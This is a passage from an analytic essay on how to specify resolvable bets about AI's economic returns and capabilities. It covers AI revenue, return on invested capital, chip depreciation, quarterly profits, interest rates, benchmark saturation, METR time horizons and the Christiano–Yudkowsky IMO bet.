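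However, both stores still had to buy an escalator. The story explains why companies that use AI may earn no extra profit, but the companies that sell it could still take in $500 billion. Their revenue will stay low while AI becomes very useful only if they compete with each other as fiercely as the stores did.

Azhar describes how that could happen. General chatbots replace specialised applications, free models that anyone can run become good enough for most work, and more efficient models need less computing. Each change removes somebody's profit margin, while users get the same help for less. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 has already fallen from $30 in 2023 to about $0.10 in 2026, according to Business Engineer.

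So far, each 10 per cent price cut has led customers to use 12 to 18 per cent more tokens, raising their spending by 1 to 6 per cent, according to Business Engineer. This is evidence against Burry's claim that cheap AI will shrink the market. But if token use started to grow less in response to price cuts, the same cuts would reduce revenue without making AI any less useful. Electric light became about 99.97 per cent cheaper between 1880 and 1920 with almost no direct effect on measured economic output. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the economist Michael Spence expects something similar of AI, whose effects he thinks may barely appear in the statistics.

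Revenue excludes free use. Economists try to measure the value of that use through consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who surveyed 1,400 people in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026. They asked users how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average answer in 2026 was $125. Multiplying that by 115 million American users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, up from $112 billion in 2025.

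A few enthusiasts account for much of that total, since the median answer was only $11.40. In *What AI is actually worth*, stevenc81 calculates that using the median would reduce the surplus to $16 billion, and after further corrections estimates it at about $25 billion. The average is the right basis for a total because heavy users' gains are real, but a few people who exaggerate can raise the total by tens of billions of dollars. The rise in the median from $3.40 to $11.40 in a year is stronger evidence that ordinary users were getting more out of AI.

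Business Engineer compares a surplus of about $14 billion a month with American revenue of about $11 billion and concludes that $3 billion to $4 billion of value goes unrecorded. The unrecorded value is actually the whole $14 billion, because consumer surplus already excludes the price users pay. Even so, the surplus is too small to explain why AI was so far from Burry's threshold. If companies had collected the entire annual surplus of $172 billion from American users, total revenue would have been about $350 billion.

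Consumer surplus is useful mainly for interpreting a low revenue figure. If revenue is low but the amount users would demand to give up AI keeps rising, competition is probably passing the gains to users, as in the escalator story. If both stagnate, it is more likely that AI has turned out less useful than its supporters expected.

### A wording that could be resolved

The two sides could agree on the following version of the test for 2027. It leaves a wide gap around $500 billion because the best estimates depend on private companies' figures and on many small decisions about what to include.

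The threshold is met if end users outside China pay more than $500 billion for generative AI products in calendar year 2027. The total includes subscriptions, usage fees and separately priced AI add-ons, with each payment counted once, at the full price the end user pays. It excludes chips, advertising, AI features with no separate price, and any computing or model access that a company buys to build or run an AI product for others. The judge will use Exponential View's first full-year estimate on this basis. If it has published none by 30 June 2028, an analyst whom both sides named when they signed will prepare one from company accounts. A total between $400 billion and $600 billion is inconclusive. Above $600 billion, the sceptic will give up the claim that the size of the software market limits spending on AI. Below $400 billion, the optimist will lower their forecast of AI revenue for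 2030, but will lower their estimate of AI's usefulness only if the median consumer surplus per user has also stopped rising.

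## Return on capital as an indicator

Companies could sell $500 billion of AI products a year and still lose money on the data centres behind them. Burry's preferred measure, return on invested capital, compares profit with the cost of earning it:

ROIC = after-tax operating profit ÷ invested capital

Operating profit leaves out interest and any gains or losses on investments in other companies. Invested capital is the money that shareholders and lenders have put into the business, which at a cloud company now consists largely of buildings and chips. Splitting the formula in two helps explain why ROIC changes:

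ROIC = (after-tax operating profit ÷ revenue) × (revenue ÷ invested capital)

A software company can write a program once and sell it many times, while a company that rents out computing has to buy more chips to sell more. If its profit margin stays at 30 per cent but each dollar of capital brings in $0.90 of revenue instead of $1.50, its return on invested capital (ROIC) falls from 45 to 27 per cent.

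In the January 2026 debate, Burry argued that the direction of return on invested capital (ROIC) predicts long-term market trends better than anything else. He said ROIC was falling fast at the big technology companies as they turned into hardware businesses, and would keep falling through 2035. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told Patel that he was counting on software to keep ROIC up during the spending. Burry thought this was only a hope.

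Patel asked why return on invested capital should matter more than total profit, and would rather own a large business that keeps growing than a small one that "basically prints cash". Patel thinks the technology companies could now sell into the labour market, which is far larger than advertising.

Suppose a company earns 40 per cent on $100 billion of capital, then invests another $200 billion at 20 per cent. Its profit doubles from $40 billion to $80 billion, while its ROIC falls from 40 to 27 per cent. If its investors could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, the profit above that level rises from $30 billion to $50 billion, so they are better off despite the lower ROIC. Burry replied to Patel that the spending must eventually return more than it costs. This company passes that test, so the two men really disagree about how much the new capital will earn.

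Burry would take a falling ROIC as a sign that competition is passing the benefit of AI to customers, as in the escalator story, so they won't pay enough for it to justify the chips. Patel could take the same fall as a sign that AI is starting to do people's work, and that companies are accepting a lower percentage return to enter a far larger market. Both expect ROIC to fall, so a fall has a likelihood ratio close to one. Burry also didn't say how far ROIC would fall, so a drop of one percentage point by 2035 would make his forecast correct.

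### Returns at the biggest spenders

Return on invested capital (ROIC) fell at four of the five biggest spenders between 2021 and 2025, according to *The Worst Is Yet to Come for AI Winners and Losers* (2026), in which the stock research firm New Constructs argues for selling their shares. The table also shows how many years each company takes to write off a server.

| Company | ROIC in 2021 | ROIC in 2025 | Server life in the accounts, 2026 |
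|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 53% | 40% | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 44% | 28% | 6 years |
| Meta | 40% | 28% | 5.5 or 6 years (sources differ) |
| Oracle | 23% | 10% | 5 or 6 years |
| Amazon | Lower than in 2025 | Higher than in 2021 | 5 years for some equipment |

Profit margins rose over the period at every company in the table except Oracle, so the fall in ROIC came from lower revenue per dollar of capital. Amazon's ROIC has since fallen too, by 3.8 percentage points to 14 per cent in mid-2026, according to *Alphabet Inc. GOOG Return on invested capital* on the data site opencapital.sh. The same site puts Apple's at 89 per cent and rising, whereas New Constructs puts it at 76 per cent in 2025 and falling. Analysts adjust profit and capital differently, so a bet on ROIC has to specify whose calculation it will use.

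These figures support the first part of Burry's forecast, but they mix AI with old businesses such as search advertising. The return on new capital is closer to the dispute:

Return on new capital = increase in after-tax operating profit ÷ increase in invested capital

Wells Fargo calculated that this return had fallen at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft from exceptional to about the level of the average large American company, according to iTiger's *4 charts show why massive AI spending has started to weigh*. *Big Tech Incremental ROIC Analysis*, from the investor's blog beelicapital, reports that Alphabet's pre-tax return on new capital fell from 75 per cent in 2024 to 22.8 per cent in 2025, which is still well above Alphabet's borrowing cost.

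Morgan Stanley's analysts were more optimistic in July 2026. They estimated returns of 31 per cent for renting out chips, 46 per cent for selling access to a model run on one's own chips, and 25 per cent for selling access to a model run on rented chips, as reported by 卜 in *帐算的过来！大摩：推理时代，生成式AI资本回报率或达25-50%*. For the rental business, they assumed a one-gigawatt data centre with 410,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each rented out 75 per cent of the time at $8.50 an hour. This would bring in $22.9 billion a year and cost about $7.6 billion. The costs leave out staff and research, and the analysts warned that actual margins would be lower for now.

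The estimated return depends most on the rental price. It is 23 per cent at $7 an hour and 39 per cent at $10. At $3, the same data centre would bring in about $8.1 billion, barely more than its costs. Rents for the older H100 chip fell from almost $8 an hour in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025, according to Research Affiliates, an investment firm.

### How long the chips last

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, and each year's share is called depreciation. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that earn $30 billion a year before depreciation. If it spreads the cost over six years, depreciation is $16.7 billion a year, leaving a profit of $13.3 billion, or a return of about 13 per cent before tax. If it spreads the cost over three years, depreciation is $33.3 billion a year, and the company reports an annual loss of $3.3 billion.

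The accounting choice affects only when the profit appears. The company's total profit depends on how long the chips actually generate revenue.

| Chips really last | Company writes them off over | Profit in years 1–3 | Profit in years 4–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6 years | $40 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 6 years | 3 years | −$10 billion | $90 billion | $80 billion |
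| 3 years | 6 years | $40 billion | −$50 billion | −$10 billion |
| 3 years | 3 years | −$10 billion | None | −$10 billion |

A company that writes off its chips over six years could report a $40 billion profit in the first three years whether it is on course for a total profit of $80 billion or a loss of $10 billion. Most of the chips bought in the AI boom are less than three years old, so current profits can't show whether the investment will be profitable.

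Burry estimated in late 2025 that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Server lives that were once three or four years are now five or six, as Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, explains. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened most of its servers' lives to five and a half. (A June 2026 article by 李, in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, gives six for Meta.)

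Cooper, an accounting analyst, doesn't think the differences show that anybody is cheating. One company may plan to sell its servers after three years and another to run them for six, and the first should deduct the expected resale price before calculating depreciation. A company that picks too long a life will also have to report the loss later. Amazon recorded about $920 million of extra charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

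Chips can physically last longer than either side's figure. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. Because these figures count from launch, a chip that Google bought two years later served for at most seven years. In one academic computing cluster, technicians replaced 0.36 per cent of A100 chips and 0.82 per cent of H100s a year, but these rates are based on only six replaced cards in total.

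Research Affiliates argues that the relevant question is how long a chip earns enough to cover its depreciation, running costs and a return for investors. By its figures, an H100 does so for about three years. Chris Brightman of the same firm put the chip's second-year profit at $36,000, a return of 137 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). After that, newer chips do the same work more cheaply and rents fall. The old chip stays switched on because its rent still covers the electricity. So Zeoli could be right about when chips leave the data centre, and Research Affiliates could be right about when they stop earning an adequate return.

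Rental prices are also imperfect evidence. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Nadella said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. But in the interview with Patel he had said that he slowed some construction to avoid being stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips. Burry called this "a bit of a smoking-gun statement".

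If chips earn most of their money early, equal yearly depreciation distorts yearly profit even when the company estimates their lifespan correctly. Suppose the $100 billion of chips earn $55 billion in the first year and $10 billion less each year after that. They still earn $180 billion over six years, but the company reports a profit of $38 billion in the first year and a loss of $12 billion in the sixth. A boom in which most chips are new therefore looks more profitable than it is.

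Depreciation also starts only when equipment enters service. Until then, companies record it as construction in progress, and Burry suspects that they will leave unwanted equipment in that category to protect their profits. This doesn't protect ROIC if the analyst counts the idle equipment as capital. With another $50 billion of chips in a warehouse, the company in the first example earns $13.3 billion on $150 billion, or 9 per cent, while an analyst who left out those chips would still get 13 per cent.

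But construction in progress can also make a sound investment look bad for a year or two. According to beelicapital, Alphabet needed about nine months to bring new projects into use from 2011 to 2019. Beelicapital attributes part of the recent fall in Alphabet's return on new capital to longer construction times. That part should reverse when the data centres open.

Depreciation will rise a lot in any case. 李 reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would spend about $750 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, against yearly depreciation of about $116 billion, and that equipment makes up about two-thirds of an AI data centre's cost. Two-thirds of one year's spending is $500 billion, which would add $83 billion a year to depreciation if written off over six years, or $167 billion a year if written off over three.

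ROIC can also improve for a bad reason. As a company depreciates its chips, the capital in the formula shrinks. At the start of the sixth year, the chips in the first example are worth $16.7 billion in the accounts, so the same $13.3 billion profit is a return of 80 per cent. A company that gave up on AI and stopped buying chips could thus report a rising ROIC for years.

### Why profit triggers misfire

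A single quarter's profit is an unreliable indicator, though it seems simpler to use than ROIC. Suppose someone had said in spring 2026 that a profitable frontier lab would convince them that AI was a real business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, even though revenue rose by almost half. That person would have had to change their mind in the summer and change it back in the autumn.

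Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to two expenses: $5 billion for computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than Anthropic's long-term ones, and $2 billion for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations. The $2 billion was not a cash payment, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. On Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which leaves out the donation charges and employees' share awards, profit rose slightly while the margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. The expensive contracts suggest that Anthropic had more demand than its computing power could meet, so they are not good evidence that AI has failed.

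Net profit would have been even more misleading. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion ($80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter), but its operating loss was only $1.3 billion. Most of the difference was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss. A sceptic who had named "a lab loses $100 billion in a year" as proof of a bubble would have been judged correct, even though most of the loss arose because investors valued the lab more highly.

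Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so the enthusiasm that caused Anthropic's loss added to Alphabet's profit. In the second quarter, Alphabet made $112.1 billion, its largest quarterly profit ever, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Its stakes in companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX gained $99 billion, as 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports. In the third quarter, those stakes lost $8.7 billion. Alphabet's net profit fell 24 per cent from a year earlier, although its operating profit rose 30 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

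Operating profit avoids these swings, but the two sides still have to choose between the amount and the margin. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while its margin improved from −150 to −109 per cent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). An optimist could point to the improved margin while a pessimist points to the larger loss. Insiders can also badly misjudge the near future. In an August podcast episode, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel (no relation to the host, Dwarkesh Patel) said that people believed OpenAI could start making a profit at some point in that third quarter.

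Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI depended on whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but that definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 The Information reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that the 2023 agreement also included a profit threshold. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the test of outperforming humans.

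A sum of money is easier to verify than general intelligence, which is presumably why OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement used one. But "ability to generate" doesn't require OpenAI to have earned the money, so the companies could have disagreed over a profit forecast. Profit also depends on much besides intelligence. A useful product that falls short of AGI might earn $100 billion over a decade if it had few competitors, and an AGI might never earn that much if three rivals sold one too. The $100 billion threshold is also less than the profit Alphabet reported in a single quarter of 2026.

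In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. According to Willison, they described the contractual definition as unchanged in February 2026. On 27 April they removed the effect of AGI on OpenAI's payments. PPC Land reports that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever its technology can do by then. With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies chose to tie the payments to a date and a cap rather than to a decision about whether AGI had arrived.

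### How much revenue would make the spending pay

Another kind of threshold is the revenue needed to justify what companies have spent. The best-known example comes from *AI's $600B Question* (2024) by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn started with Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year. He doubled that because chips make up about half the cost of running a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies renting the computing could keep a 50 per cent gross margin. The result was $600 billion. He generously assumed $100 billion of AI revenue, which left a gap of $500 billion.

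The same method had given $200 billion in 2023. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia's data-centre sales ran at about $326 billion a year, which gives a threshold of $1.3 trillion. Customers were paying about $120 billion a year for generative AI. By this measure, the shortfall widened even as AI revenue grew, because spending grew too. Anyone using Cahn's figure as an indicator would need to say whether the threshold stays at $600 billion or rises with Nvidia's sales.

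The time period is also easy to misread. In the 2023 version, Cahn described the required sum as revenue over the chips' lifetime. If the chips last six years, a $600 billion requirement for one year's purchases works out to $100 billion a year. If companies buy the same amount every year, the requirement reaches $600 billion a year only once six years' purchases are in use at the same time.

In November 2025, JPMorgan's analysts estimated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to return 10 per cent. That was equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. In June 2026, generative AI revenue outside China was just over a quarter of the required level.

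Estimates like this depend heavily on how long the chips last. To return 10 per cent a year on their original cost, the $100 billion of chips in the earlier example would have to earn $26.7 billion a year before depreciation if they lasted six years, but $43.3 billion if they lasted three. Burry and his critics disagree about chip life, so a threshold needs to state the life it assumes.

The requirement will keep growing if companies follow their plans. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $1.1 trillion over the past five years, and analysts expect another $5.3 trillion by 2030. In S&P Global's account of past investment booms, the turn comes when the next investment no longer earns more than it costs to finance. Two people in Burry's and Patel's positions could test for that directly:

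The threshold is met if the combined after-tax operating profit of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rises from financial year 2025 to financial year 2028 by at least 10 per cent of the capital they added between the ends of financial years 2024 and 2027. Capital includes equipment not yet in service. If a company changes the estimated useful life of its servers, the judge will remove the disclosed effect from its profit.

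The one-year lag gives new data centres time to open. The 10 per cent threshold is a rough estimate of the cost of capital, and the two sides could choose another figure. Advertising profits could still push the result over the threshold, so careful forecasters would also agree on how much the advertising businesses would have grown without AI.

### Signs in the wider economy

If AI transforms the economy, the effects should eventually appear outside technology companies' accounts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, meaning growth that keeps accelerating as computers improve. His argument depends on how easily computing can replace other things that people buy or that companies use in production.

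Suppose products based on computing improve by 50 per cent a year and everything else by 1 per cent. If people spend 2 per cent of their money on computing, average living standards rise by about 2 per cent a year. If they spend 20 per cent, living standards rise by about 11 per cent. So faster computers can greatly speed up growth only if computing takes a rising share of spending. That share rises when people buy so much more after each price cut that they spend more in total, as AI companies' customers have done so far with tokens. Similarly, computers used in production have to be able to take over people's work instead of waiting for people to finish their part.

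Nordhaus turned this into several tests using national statistics, including whether productivity growth is speeding up, whether a rising share of national income goes to the owners of capital, and whether the capital stock is growing faster than output. Most of the results were negative. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that he concluded the singularity was not near.

His data predate the current AI boom and measure how well computers had replaced workers up to then. People who expect rapid change could accept all of his results, because they think AI will soon replace workers much more easily. Some of the tests could also give false positives. Trillions of dollars of new data centres would raise the stock of capital even if half the chips sat idle, and capital's share of income can rise because monopolies charge more. Faster productivity growth would be the most convincing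 sign, but optimists and sceptics could both expect productivity growth to stay ordinary until AI was already doing much of the economy's work.

Interest rates might give an earlier warning because they depend on what people expect. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish start with a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

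r = ρ + δ + θg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in 2045, or if they expect to be dead by then. Investors who expect AI to bring either riches or extinction should therefore save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

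The three researchers compared real interest rates on inflation-protected bonds in many countries with professional forecasts of economic growth, and found that rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. When they first published the argument in January 2023, the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of about 1.5 per cent. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. An investor who did expect it could bet on rates rising, or borrow cheaply and spend the money.

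How strong this evidence is depends on how confident the believers are. Suppose impatience is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With it, consumption grows by 2 per cent for 15 years and then by 30 per cent for another 15. Averaging the value of a 30-year bond over the two futures gives these real rates:

| Chance that investors give transformative AI | 30-year real interest rate |
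|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first as investors come to think AI is more likely to transform the economy, because the bond keeps most of its value in a future without that transformation. A low rate is strong evidence that investors are not certain AI will transform the economy. But a 20 per cent chance that it will adds only 0.7 percentage points to the rate, and a change in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide that increase.

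The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. A worker who expects AI to take their job has reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Borrowing to pay for data centres pushes rates up. In the August podcast, Dwarkesh and Dylan Patel discussed whether this borrowing could raise rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI. Companies borrowing at that scale expect good returns, but they don't necessarily expect growth of 30 per cent a year. A rise in real rates could therefore look like evidence that markets expect transformative AI when it mostly reflected demand for loans.

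Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the market's reaction more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors expected slower growth after a release or thought extreme outcomes had become less likely. Those investors may have been wrong. A forecaster who uses interest rates is testing what bond buyers believe about AI, and bond buyers have no special knowledge of what the next model will do.

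Return on capital directly measures what investors earn, but AI capability affects it only through what customers will pay and what the service costs to provide. Settling a disagreement about what AI can do requires measuring its performance on the tasks themselves.

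## Capability thresholds and how they fail to resolve

Capability measures are closer than revenue or profit to what people are usually arguing about. If a sceptic thinks AI can't do research-level mathematics, a set of research-level problems tests that directly. Results also come quickly, because labs often publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model. But benchmarks have no equivalent of the accounting rules that define revenue. The people who run a benchmark can change its questions, leave new models untested or retire it, and any of these can decide a bet.

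### Five benchmarks and four risk levels

The forecasts in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were much more accurate for benchmarks than for lab revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. The table gives Epoch AI's published results. Scores in brackets include o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
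|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

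The AI Futures Project noted that this accuracy would "naively" suggest the world is on course for human-level AI by 2030, but respondents who expected it later were just as accurate.

Several of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. Epoch AI first gave OSWorld's final score as 66.3 per cent and later changed it to 72.6, which would have reversed the outcome of a bet on whether the score would reach 70 per cent. An update in July 2025 also altered most of OSWorld's tasks, its maintainers have since rewritten about 10 per cent of the instructions, and 10 per cent of the tasks rely on live data from the web. The starting and final scores therefore come from partly different tests.

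The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. A score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and 1 matches human experts. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on the five tasks. If it had averaged less than about 0.68 on the other two, its overall score would have been below 1, and a bet on AI beating the experts would have lost. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. A matching Manifold question, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, specified "the original 7" tasks but named AI Digest, which used five, as its source. For AI Digest's interim update, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers had read another model's five-task score off a graph by eye.

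FrontierMath's starting and final scores came from different testers. OpenAI measured o3 at about 24 per cent, while Epoch AI's best figure was 18.7 per cent, so progress over the year was either 17 or 22 percentage points, depending on the starting score. AI Digest acknowledged in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* that it had not known of a Cybench evaluation by the US AI Safety Institute while the survey was running.

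Whether a model reaches a threshold near the top of a benchmark's scale can depend more on the quality of the questions than on the model. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5 per cent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The survey's median forecast of 88 per cent for December was also too high. Epoch AI thinks that 5 to 10 per cent of the questions are faulty, and all the models it had run had together solved only 87 per cent. To reach the survey's median, one model would have had to solve more problems than all of them combined.

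The survey also asked about risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 document in which the company rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

| Risk area | Rise in the rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |
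| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The persuasion question has no outcome because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. Forecasters could guard against this by specifying the 2023 version of the framework. They would also have to name someone else to apply the old definition, because OpenAI would no longer publish ratings under it.

OpenAI also decides what to report. The cybersecurity question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* depended on whether a model would be "reported by OpenAI" at medium or higher. A "no" could have meant that the models lacked the ability or that OpenAI preferred not to announce it. Some respondents expected labs to play down dangerous abilities, which is one reason they underestimated both the Cybench score and the weapons rating. Many also misjudged how the weapons threshold worked. They argued that helping an expert develop a new kind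 of threat was too hard for a model, but a model could also meet the threshold by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training.

### When the test wears out

Saturation does more harm to comparisons between models than to bets on a single threshold. Suppose two people bet on whether a model will solve half of a set of very hard problems by the end of 2027, and a model solves nearly all of them a year early. The bet resolves without dispute. But anyone who had planned to use those problems to compare the models of 2027 would need another test, since two models of very different ability could both score 98 per cent.

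Forecasters tend to choose benchmarks that AI systems saturate too soon. A benchmark that looks hard enough to last three years may be saturated in one. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, though AI experts underestimated it too.

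A composite score lasts longer than a single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*, so new tests can replace saturated ones. But an index score of 175 doesn't correspond to any particular task. A sceptic can easily say what it would mean for AI to solve a research problem, but would struggle to say what a ten-point rise in the index would mean.

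The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly on a single try, but only 80 correctly on every one of five tries. It would meet a 90 per cent threshold under the first rule but not the second. The right rule depends on the claim being tested. A mathematician who can check a proof needs the model to succeed only once, but a company that lets an agent pay its bills needs it to succeed every time.

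The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real, paid freelance projects. It measures how often an agent's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. A high score is harder to dismiss as skill at taking tests than a high score on a mathematics test.

A score of 40 per cent wouldn't mean that AI could take over 40 per cent of freelance work, because a client who can't predict which four projects in ten will turn out well would still have to check all ten and pay somebody to redo six.

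### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known capability measure. METR estimates how long each task in a large set would take a skilled person, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Because h is measured in human working time, it has no maximum, and a forecaster can explain in plain words what a one-week horizon would mean.

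The choice of a 50 per cent success rate also affects how forecasts are scored. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Someone who predicted that AI would "handle one-hour tasks" in 2025 was therefore right if the test was 50 per cent success, but wrong if it was 80 per cent.

METR's measure has no top score, but it becomes imprecise once a model can do nearly all of the tasks. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of a figure between 15 and 40. The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By early March Cotra thought the forecast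 was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted METR's long tasks, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than Cotra's range at both ends. METR could not have said with any confidence whether Opus 4.6 had already reached 24 hours.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the estimates of how long the tasks take people, many of which rest on a few attempts or on a guess. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A forecaster would therefore do better to name a doubling time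 than a horizon, though ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR may have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias both.

The difficulty of multiplying an AI time horizon by a given factor also depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolated from the first increase to the second would have overestimated the speed of progress.

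METR updated the measure in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The post's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks are closer than the older ones to the daily work of the labs' researchers, but their scores depend on the marker's judgement. A bet made before the November update also needs a rule on whether the new tasks count.

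### Three bets

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) grew out of their argument about how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, that an AI built before the contest could win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. They staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, the base-2 logarithm of 16/8, if an AI could win gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none could.

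Christiano also wrote down how the result would change his forecasts, which few people do. A gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a sudden take-off from 30 to 50 per cent. If the AI could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise both by less.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes. Three clauses still caused trouble:

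- The IMO Grand Challenge, from which the two men took their conditions, required the AI to be open source before the contest. Yudkowsky had rejected this in advance as an obstacle unrelated to capability.
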